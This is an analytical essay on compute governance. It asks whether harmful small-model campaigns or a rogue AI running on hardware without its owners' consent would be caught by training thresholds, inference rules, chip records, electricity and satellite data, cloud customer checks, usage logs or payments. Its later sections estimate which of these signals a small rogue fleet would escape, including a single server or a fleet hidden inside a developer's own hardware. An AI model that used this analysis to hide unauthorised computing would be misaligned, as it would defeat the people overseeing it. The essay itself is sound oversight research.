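Byrnes's basement group would escape notice because it would need so few chips. A more hopeful argument says that small models would still give themselves away, through the total amount of computing that serious harm requires:

1. A model small enough to run on a few chips is weaker than the best models of its day.
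2. To do serious harm, a weak model has to run for a long time or in a great many copies.
3. Either way, it uses a great deal of compute.
4. A great deal of compute takes a great deal of hardware.
5. Outsiders can see a great deal of hardware.
6. Therefore dangerous activity stays visible even if the models shrink.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that if the worst risks come from the most capable models, and training compute determines a model's capability, then overseeing large computing clusters addresses those risks. A government that controlled the clusters could also limit how many copies a developer ran.

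The argument works well for an execution-type catastrophe. A million copies of a model with 30 billion weights, each writing 100 tokens a second, need about 3,000 H100s running at full rated speed, or 30,000 running at a tenth of that speed. This is a seventeenth of what the 500-billion-weight model needed in the earlier calculation, but still enough to fill a data centre.

The second step fails for a design-type catastrophe, because the AI has to produce only one result. The fourth step is also weak, because a large total amount of compute requires a lot of hardware only if someone needs the work done quickly.

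How much compute a small model needs for a design depends mostly on *p*, its chance of success per attempt. Suppose each attempt takes 10 million tokens, the model has 30 billion weights, and the user wants a 95% chance of at least one success. At a tenth of an H100's rated speed, the search takes:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3 million | 285 years |
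| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 104 days |
| One in two | 5 | 4 hours |

In the first row, a group that wanted its answer within a year would need 285 chips and a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer. The aggregate-demand argument has some force there, but not once the model improves to one success in a thousand, which a single chip could find in a few months. So the argument holds for designs only while small models can barely produce them.

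### Four campaigns on ten old chips

Many smaller harms already need very little compute. In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND study, Puri (2026) first measures how fast small models improve. Puri took scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests, which covered mathematics, science questions, reasoning and following instructions. Puri then estimated how large a model had to be, at each date, to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

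That result has limits. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so the study tracks how fast the models needed for middling performance are shrinking. Its data also leave out the largest private models. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune their models to well-known tests. The paper is dated January 2026, but the year it describes probably ended around May 2025, the access date listed for most of its web sources.

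Puri then estimated the compute that four kinds of campaign would take, basing each on real events.

| Campaign | Real events | What the AI produces in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | A 2015 fraud that cost the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti more than $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | About 13,000 automated accounts that posted some 65,000 messages about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
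| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams that imitate a relative | Spoken replies within one or two seconds |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images | About 100,000 images in one to three months |

Puri estimated the compute for each campaign by running small open models on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and measuring the arithmetic and memory traffic needed for each piece of text, image or speech. The simulation then randomly varied the size of the campaign and the model. Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold, in case the AI also had to research its victims or reason at length, and lowered the bottom estimates tenfold, in case attackers used more efficient software. A single V100, or the processor of a high-end Apple desktop, could handle most of the resulting range. Ten V100s provide more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign, and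 Puri says a buyer could find them on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

A rough check supports this for the disinformation case. The largest version has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Generating them with a 30-billion-weight model takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 could do this in under an hour at a tenth of its rated speed.

The simulation assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for the job, and Puri says nobody has fully proven this. The study cites experiments in which a model with 7 billion weights was about as politically persuasive as many larger ones, and in which listeners recognised fake voices only about 60% of the time. Those experiments tested single messages and recordings, so they do not show that a small model could run a fraud for two weeks without a person correcting it. Puri expects models of this size to be good enough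 soon, if they are not already.

### Why regulators can't simply lower the limit

Puri also asked whether a lower compute threshold could stop these campaigns, and compared their compute with that of five ordinary uses of AI. Training a system that recommends products or advertisements took 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10^17 to 10^18, and recognising objects for four hours of automated driving took 10^16 to 10^17. Screening a day's email for a company of 1,000 people took 10^14 to 10^15, and transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre took 10^13 to 10^14.

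The paper says that each of these workloads needs more compute than any of the campaigns, but its own numbers don't support that. By the calculation above, the disinformation campaign takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP, far more than the call centre. The email figure also seems to be wrong. If a thousand employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, the total is 10 million tokens, but Puri's calculation uses 800,000. Correcting this raises email screening to about 10^16 FLOP, the bottom of the campaign's range.

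The policy conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. Harmful and ordinary uses overlap in how much compute they need, so a compute limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop protein research and many companies' routine work.

None of the four campaigns is a catastrophe in the sense used here. Like an execution-type catastrophe, they involve repeated work, but on a tiny scale. By comparison, the earlier example of an AI holding a conversation with each of 100 million people needed about 2,500 H100s for a week. Puri accepts that rules on compute would help against threats that grow with scale, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance, but says somebody designing a deadly pathogen might need very little compute. The study therefore weakens the aggregate-demand argument when applied to fraud and design, but not for campaigns on the scale of a country.

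### How fast the hardware for a fixed task shrinks

Suppose a campaign needs 1,000 H100-equivalents today, and the compute needed for the same work falls tenfold every year. The campaign would need 100 after one year and 10 after two. Anyone watching for clusters of 1,000 chips would stop seeing it within months.

Ruiloba Portilla collects several estimates of the yearly fall, and they vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. Another analyst, Scher, estimated that the price per token falls by a factor of about 82 a year.

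Ruiloba Portilla preferred to measure the cost of running a whole set of tests, since a model with cheap tokens may use a lot of them. He calculated what it cost to run the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests for language models, on the cheapest model that reached each score. The median fall in cost was 73-fold a year. A weighted average gave an implausible 32,000-fold, which he attributes mainly to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was so expensive that every later model looked cheap by comparison. Without the score level it distorted, the weighted average was 27-fold.

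Other comparisons give much slower rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate a rate of threefold a year, counting only better algorithms. Puri notes that GPT-4.1 performs about as well as the original GPT-4 on many tests at roughly a fifteenth of the price. OpenAI released them about two years apart, so the price of similar performance fell a little less than fourfold a year.

The table applies these rates to the campaign that starts with 1,000 H100-equivalents.

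| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 10 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Genewein and colleagues, algorithms only | 333 | 111 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | The round figure above | 100 | 10 | 2 years |
| 27 times | Ruiloba Portilla, without the outlier | 37 | 1.4 | 1.4 years |
| 50 times | Epoch AI's median | 20 | 0.4 | 1.2 years |
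| 73 times | Ruiloba Portilla's median | 14 | 0.2 | 1.1 years |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Prices fall when chips get cheaper and when companies compete harder, but neither reduces the number of H100-equivalents a task uses. Price determines what a poor group can afford, but efficiency matters more for whether its hardware would stand out, and the slow estimates are the better guide to that. Puri's tenfold fall in size is more relevant to hardware than any price is, since a model with a tenth of the weights needs about a tenth of the compute per token. However, it covers only one year and moderate scores.

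How fast the price falls also depends on the starting point. The first model to reach a new score is often large and inefficient, and the price of reaching that score drops quickly over the following months. The price would probably fall more slowly for a campaign that relied on older, well-optimised abilities.

All these rates describe a fixed task, but an opponent who responds changes the task. If the defenders' AI also improves tenfold a year, an intrusion campaign that needs 1,000 chips to keep up with them today may still need 1,000 in two years. The amount of hardware needed to find one flaw in an old, unpatched program would keep falling. As AI becomes more efficient, design work therefore becomes easier to hide much faster than a long campaign against active defenders does.

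### Access, performance and warning time

Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences of cheaper AI. Under the *access effect*, training a model to a given level costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Under the *performance effect*, the same money buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. They write the relationship as:

***p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))**

Here *i* is the money invested in training compute and *p* is the model's performance, not the chance of success per attempt. The function *f*ₕ turns dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*ₐ turns operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, and a given investment buys more performance.

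They illustrate this with a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, each of whom keeps spending the same amount. Any model above a certain level of performance has a dangerous capability. The large developer reaches that level first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the company reaches it, the developer may have found a second, more dangerous capability.

The warning time is the delay between a large developer reaching a capability and everyone else being able to reach it. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price two years later, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Suppose a capability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion to train. At that rate, a group with $1 million could afford to train a model with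 the same capability after roughly six years, or three years if costs fell tenfold a year.

Real warning times could be longer or much shorter. Large developers have kept raising their spending, so they reach each new capability sooner than the simple model implies, which lengthens the warning. But the warning ends as soon as a developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because the group then needs only enough hardware to run the model. In Puri's simulations, that was a handful of old chips.

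Someone other than a large developer might also build a dangerous specialised model. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's total. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models but allow that some biological tools could be exceptions. Watching the largest clusters would give no advance notice of such tools.

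Warning time helps only if the developer notices the capability and tells somebody. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, developers may miss dangerous capabilities, and they want governments to require large developers to report what they find.

Because of the performance effect, a large developer could use its better model to find software flaws and have them fixed before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues add that this can work even when further improvements in the model stop helping, because the leader can still run more copies, or faster ones. The aggregate-demand argument therefore also applies to defense, since an attacker's lack of hardware is a disadvantage even if nobody detects the attack.

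Defence looks harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues think a very capable model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. The lead would then be useful mainly for preparation, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They conclude that if defence fails and the danger is severe enough, governments may have to restrict the models themselves.

### Rules about training

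Current rules mostly cover training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three regimes, none of which places any obligation on inference. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is in force, a United States reporting rule at 10^26 FLOP has been revoked, and Britain has only non-statutory guidance.

Supporters of training thresholds accept that they measure danger only roughly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls a threshold a filter that picks out models for closer examination. Regulators can estimate training compute before a run begins and check it afterwards, and a high threshold leaves universities and small firms alone. The article notes that for a widely used model, total inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A training threshold would therefore miss most of the compute used in an execution-type catastrophe.

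Ruiloba Portilla defends thresholds by arguing that training still limits what a model can do with extra inference. He compared two OpenAI models with public weights, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. The smaller one gained more on the tau2-bench test, and he suggests it does better on easier tasks in general. If dangerous tasks resemble the harder tests, a limit on training would still hold back the models people could use for them.

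MIRI's proposed international agreement sets much lower limits, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and oversight above 10^22. Byrnes's hypothetical basement project, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would be just large enough to need approval, though nobody could enforce the rule without knowing about the project. The design search in the earlier example also used 10^22 FLOP, but it would not count because it was inference, not training.

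Developers can also use inference to produce training data. They can spend a lot of compute on a model's careful answers, train a successor of the same size on them, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla finds the evidence for such a loop circumstantial, though falling inference costs make it cheaper to try. The EU's rule partly accounts for this, because it counts the compute that developers use to generate artificial training data.

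### Rules about inference

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern inference and sorts them by purpose. Some monitor use, for example by counting the tokens in each request, identifying customers and recording which region served them. Others verify those records, for instance by running the model inside protected hardware that can prove what software it ran. The rest enforce limits, for example by blocking certain outputs, capping the rate of use or shutting a system down.

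Fifteen of the 20 already have some commercial basis at a major provider, but Ansari's top rating means only that a provider sells the underlying technology, even if nobody has built it into a working rule. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

Ansari then tested each method against 12 combinations of adversary role and capability. Counting tokens per request was adequate in three, partly adequate in one, inadequate in two, and not applicable in the other six. No method was adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Someone who retrains a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, though controls on the provider's platform may remain in place.

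The largest gap is users' own hardware. Ansari rates models that commercial providers serve, and treats open-weight models on private machines as outside the reach of those ratings. Almost everything in Puri's simulations falls into that gap.

Cloud companies that rent out chips fall between the two cases. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, considers three things these companies could check: who the customer is, what the customer's AI is doing, and whether the pattern of computing looks unusual. Customers who rent bare hardware to run their own models are the hardest to inspect, because inspecting them without exposing their data may require new technology. Watching for unusual patterns could in principle catch a search for software flaws, because such a search benefits from heavy inference. But Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether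 it would stand out from other customers' work.

They think the checks are most promising in combination. A sudden rise in a customer's computing, together with an automatic warning about dangerous content, might justify a closer look unless the customer had a known legitimate purpose. But they say nobody has studied in depth whether this is legally, technically and commercially feasible.

Rules aimed at customers would also miss what developers do internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's own tests. Ansari reports that the EU's law covers models developers use internally, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out what this requires at the inference stage.

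| Rule | Design-type case | Execution-type case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on training compute | Flags a large model before release; misses small models and anyone who later runs published weights | Flags the model, but takes no account of how many copies run |
| Token records, identity checks and filters at a company that serves models | Can catch a request whose content is suspicious; the amount of use would look normal | Can catch heavy use and cut it off, unless the attacker spreads it over many accounts |
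| Checks by companies that rent out chips | Very little, since eight chips for ten weeks is a small order | Can catch a customer who rents thousands of chips without a plausible reason |
| Any of these inference rules, if the attacker owns the hardware | Nothing | Nothing, which leaves only signs of the hardware itself, such as chip purchases and power use |

If no compute rule would catch a design, governments can still control what the attacker needs next. Pilz and colleagues suggest DNA screening and controls on laboratory equipment, and Puri recommends protecting the materials and datasets an attack depends on. For a pathogen, these controls apply to the stages that take the most people and time. Exploiting a software flaw has no such stage, so the main protection is to find and fix the flaw first.

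## Could a rogue AI's computing go unnoticed among ordinary AI use?

A *rogue AI* here means an AI that runs on hardware without the consent of the people responsible for that hardware. It might be a copy on a company's servers that nobody at the company started, or one on rented chips whose owner believes a human customer is using them. The "rogue actors" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) are instead terrorist groups and small pariah states.

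A rogue AI's computing would stand out only if it differed from lawful computing in amount or kind, so how easy it is to notice depends partly on how much lawful AI computing there is.

### The size of the background

The figure of 15 million H100-equivalents used above dates from January 2026. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Fewer were running then, because chips take time to install. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

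The stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the total stock grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a stock of 20 million at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026.

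The 4.6-fold growth in Li's title refers to the number of AI agents the chips could serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of the finding, explains that this measure also depends on memory and on how fast data moves between chips. On this measure, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight of the older H200s, though its advantage in arithmetic speed is much smaller. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. Even so, a small fleet of new chips can run many more agents than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

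Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of the world's AI chips used for inference. If the rest of the world had matched OpenAI's even split in 2025, about 8 million of the 16 million running chips would have been doing inference.

Even less is known about what most of the other chips are doing. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which leaves roughly 10 million running elsewhere. Epoch AI lists likely uses, such as smaller language-model companies, image generation, robotics and the programs that recommend posts and advertisements, but does not estimate how much computing each one uses. A rogue AI would therefore be running among millions of chips whose uses no outsider has broken down.

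### Shares and megawatts

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at once would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplies each chip's maximum power by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. Across 20 million H100-equivalents, the average is 1.5 kilowatts each. Newer hardware needs less power for the same computing capacity. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 works out to about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent.

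An average American home uses 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), which is an average of 1.2 kilowatts. The table uses that figure for comparison.

| H100-equivalents | Share of the 20 million sold | Power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005%, or one in 200,000 | 0.15 megawatts | 120 |
| 10,000 | 0.05%, or one in 2,000 | 15 megawatts | 12,000 |
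| 1,000,000 | 5%, or one in 20 | 1,500 megawatts | 1.2 million |

The shares are smaller when measured against all the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running all year at full power would have added 0.03% to that, and a million would have added 2.7%. Total consumption grew by 17% that year anyway, and consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

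### Chip sales records

Public sales figures are too rough to reveal even a million missing chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell. For most chips and periods, the high end of its range is about twice the low end. It covers five large designers but omits smaller ones, and it does not explicitly account for retired chips. The estimate of running chips is 12 million or 16 million depending on the assumed installation time, and that difference alone is four times the largest fleet in the table.

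Outsiders can miss a lot of computing even when they are looking for it, as attempts to count China's chips show. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in, made at home and used remotely in other countries, for a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, which works back from the needs of China's AI models, gave nearly the same total. ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because outsiders can't see the smuggling or the remote use. A rogue AI's fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.4% of the 2.8 million.

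Private records are much more detailed. Chip designers and server makers know whom they sold to, and customs offices know what crossed a border. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories of high-end chips and use chips that can report their location. An inspector with such records could in principle notice that a few hundred chips had gone missing. The records would also have to follow old chips, because in the RAND study ten data-centre chips from 2017 were enough for a fraud campaign. Hendrycks and colleagues say that verifying that owners have scrapped obsolete chips is one of the hard problems.

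If a rogue AI ran on chips that stayed where their lawful owner had put them, none of these records, including inventory and location, would change. Purchases by a front company would appear in the records, but they could be hard to pick out among those of hundreds of new firms in an industry whose hardware tripled in a year.

### Electricity and satellite images

A million H100-equivalents would be very hard to hide from satellites, which can pick out the cooling equipment on the roofs and grounds of large data centres. Ostrovsky reproduces an image of a Meta site with that equipment outlined. The IEA also tracks AI sites by satellite, and reports that the capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. A million H100-equivalents would draw 1,500 megawatts, almost as much as Seattle at its peak.

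Computers drawing 15 megawatts would fit in part of an ordinary data centre, and 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a single rack of recent chips. Electricity meters are more useful than satellites for detecting computing at those scales. A utility would know if a warehouse began to draw 15 megawatts, and even 150 kilowatts would be unusual for a house. But the utility would not know what the machines were for, and outsiders seldom see its data. The IEA says open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

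Some sites bypass the grid by burning gas for their own power. The IEA thinks such generators might supply 15 to 27 GW to data centres by 2030. They leave other traces, such as air pollution. Ostrovsky reports that when xAI installed gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels jumped in the surrounding neighbourhoods.

Electrical signals can distinguish AI from much other machinery. The IEA says the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half its rated capacity within a second. That pattern would be the same whether or not the AI had permission to run. A rise in a data centre's power use would also be weak evidence of a rogue AI by itself, because operators fill new buildings gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

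### Customer checks at cloud companies

Cloud companies are better placed than utilities to notice a rogue AI's computing, because they know who rents each chip. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government that reached agreements with a few firms would therefore cover most of the hardware. The remaining 29%, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, is spread over many more owners.

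*Know-your-customer* rules, which governments already apply to banks, require a company to establish who its customers are before serving them. Ansari describes proposals to extend these rules to advanced AI, with cloud companies keeping the records and checking them on the government's behalf. ChinaTalk also supports such rules, arguing that the United States cannot otherwise learn how Chinese firms use rented chips.

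The checks work best for large training runs, where an identifiable customer commits to a long job. Inference arrives as a very large number of small requests, many of them from other programs, so Ansari expects the checks to be harder to apply there. A company might question a stranger who wanted 10,000 chips, but it would be unlikely to question a request for a hundred.

Lawful customers also make sudden, enormous requests for computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of its successor. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's spending on compute would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of that year to $6 billion in the second. An alarm based only on fast growth would have flagged Anthropic.

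### Usage logs

Companies that serve AI models can see how many tokens each customer uses, and often the text itself. Suppose 10,000 rogue copies ran through such a service, each writing 100 tokens a second and reading 25 tokens for each one it wrote. Together they would process about 26 million tokens a second. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimates that all providers together process around 5 billion a second, so the copies would account for about 0.5% of the total.

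A single customer of that size would be one of the largest, but not the only one. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to reports that Epoch AI cites, which averages 23 million a second. Nobody could distinguish Meta's staff from the rogue copies using a log that records only the amount of use. The content of the requests might reveal the difference, since engineers and rogue AIs presumably ask for different things. But reading customers' requests affects their privacy far more than recording the size of a training run does. Ansari says the law on such monitoring is much less developed than the technology.

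If a rogue AI runs on its developer's own machines, the developer may be best placed to notice it. Its engineers can list every process and ask who started it, so in principle they could notice a single copy. In practice, much of the work on those machines is experimental and irregular. Ostrovsky shows that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI. The rest goes to trials, failures and models that the public never sees. The volume of records is also an obstacle, as it was for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

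### Payments

Payments have received less study than the other signals, but the amount a rogue AI would have to pay can be estimated from rental prices. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its fleet averaged about a million H100-equivalents. That is about $16,000 a year for each one. Anthropic's deal with xAI costs up to $15 billion a year, or at most $50,000 for each H100-equivalent in Colossus 1.

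At those rates, 100 H100-equivalents would cost between $1.6 million and $5 million a year, ten thousand would cost $160 million to $500 million, and a million would cost $16 billion to $50 billion. Banks and the cloud company's billing department would have records of these payments. A new customer that spent $200 million a year with no known investors or products ought to attract their attention, but one that spent $2 million would look like a small software firm with a research budget.

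A rogue AI that uses someone else's chips doesn't pay for them, so the signs appear on the victim's side. The victim may notice an unexplained rise in its cloud bill, or find that its own work has slowed because the chips are busy. Companies that expect their AI costs to grow several-fold in a year could easily overlook a rise of a few per cent.

### One real case among 100,000 customers

Suppose a monitoring program watches 100,000 large customers, exactly one of which is hosting a rogue AI. The program wrongly flags 1% of the lawful customers.

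1. The number of lawful customers is 99,999, and 1% of that is about 1,000 false alarms.
2. If the program always catches the real case, it produces about 1,001 alarms.
3. The chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

If each alarm takes ten hours to investigate, one round of monitoring takes about 10,000 hours, a year's work for five people. Monthly checks would produce 12,000 alarms a year, though many would come from customers investigators had already cleared.

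The investigators need other kinds of evidence to shorten the list. In this example, which uses invented rates, each further check clears nine in ten of the remaining lawful customers. Every check, including the first, has a 90% chance of keeping the real case on the list.

| Evidence | Lawful customers still on the list | Chance that the real case is still on it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing looks unusual | 1,000 | 90% |
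| No real business or person explains it | 100 | 81% |
| The money comes from an unexpected source | 10 | 73% |
| An inspection finds software that the customer cannot account for | 1 | 66% |

Four checks cut the list to two names, but they miss the real case about a third of the time. In practice the list would also shrink less, because the checks are not independent. A young company that grows very quickly may have unusual computing, a thin public record and unfamiliar investors all at once. If each later check cleared only half of the remaining lawful customers, 125 would be left.

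Asking each flagged customer whether it recognises the work running in its account would be a very effective way for the cloud company to detect theft. An automatic message to 1,000 customers costs almost nothing, and most lawful customers could answer within a day. A customer whose chips somebody else was using would probably say it didn't recognise the work. The question would be much less useful if the customer itself was a front.

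The base-rate problem also gets much smaller as fleets get larger, because the world has only so many chips. Even if customers with 10,000 H100-equivalents each held all of the world's 20 million, there could be only 2,000 of them, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 20 false alarms. Investigators could visit those 20, and perhaps all 2,000 customers. At a million each, there could be at most 20 customers. But at 100 each, there could be 200,000 customers and 2,000 false alarms. The 100,000 customers in the example can average no more than 200 H100-equivalents each, so the example describes the range where false alarms cause the most trouble.

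### Does growth give a rogue AI away?

A rogue AI that wants more copies has to keep getting more hardware, and each addition gives somebody a chance to notice. Starting from one eight-chip server, a fleet reaches about 8,000 chips after ten doublings. If others have a 10% chance of noticing at each doubling, the chance of going unnoticed through all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. With a 20% chance each time, it falls to 11%. A fleet that stopped at 64 chips would need only three doublings and, with a 10% chance each time, would go unnoticed 73% of the time.

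Adding computing power also takes time that an AI cannot shorten by thinking faster. xAI, which was in a hurry and had no reason to hide, took 122 days to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation, enough for about 93,000 H100-equivalents at 1.5 kilowatts each. Renting is quicker, but only where a cloud company has spare chips, and Epoch AI describes the supply in 2026 as tight.

Lawful users would also have far more hardware for the search. The five largest developers have 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 600 times as many as a rogue fleet of 10,000. If they used 1% of that hardware to look for intruders and repair weak systems, that share would still be six times the size of the fleet. Searching logs is easy to divide among many machines, so how much the extra hardware helps depends mainly on whether the developers look.

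But the total stock of AI hardware is growing quickly. A campaign that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would use one in 2,000 of those sold by the end of 2025. If the stock triples each year and better algorithms cut the hardware needed for the same work to a third each year, the slowest estimate given earlier, the campaign would use about 3,300 out of 60 million after one year, or one in 18,000. After two years it would use one in 162,000. Its power use would shrink too. The IEA says the energy needed for a single AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year.

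This calculation makes hiding look easier than it would be in some cases. A company with 20 servers would still see that one was busy with unexplained work, however many servers there were elsewhere. Growth in the world's stock of servers makes a rogue AI's computing harder to spot in sales totals, national electricity use or satellite images, but it matters much less to someone comparing a customer's current use with their past use. The owner's records are therefore likely to stay useful for longer than any outside estimate.

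The larger difficulty is that one eight-chip server might be enough to start a takeover. That server would draw about as much power as ten American homes, and renting it at the rates above would cost between $128,000 and $400,000 a year. It would not stand out in any of the outside signals. Only the people running it would have much chance of noticing, and only if they questioned what it was doing.

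A rogue fleet of a million H100-equivalents could hardly stay secret at its own site, where it would be one of at most 20 fleets that size. It could go unnoticed inside a developer's existing fleet, where the buildings, power bills and chip purchases would all have a lawful explanation. It is less clear whether a fleet of around 10,000 would be noticed, because different organisations would hold the evidence. The chip seller would have a record of the delivery, the utility of the power use, the cloud company of the customer's name and the bank of who paid. Each record would probably look ordinary alone, but an investigator who could compare all four for at most 2,000 customers would have a fair chance of finding the customer whose records did not fit together.
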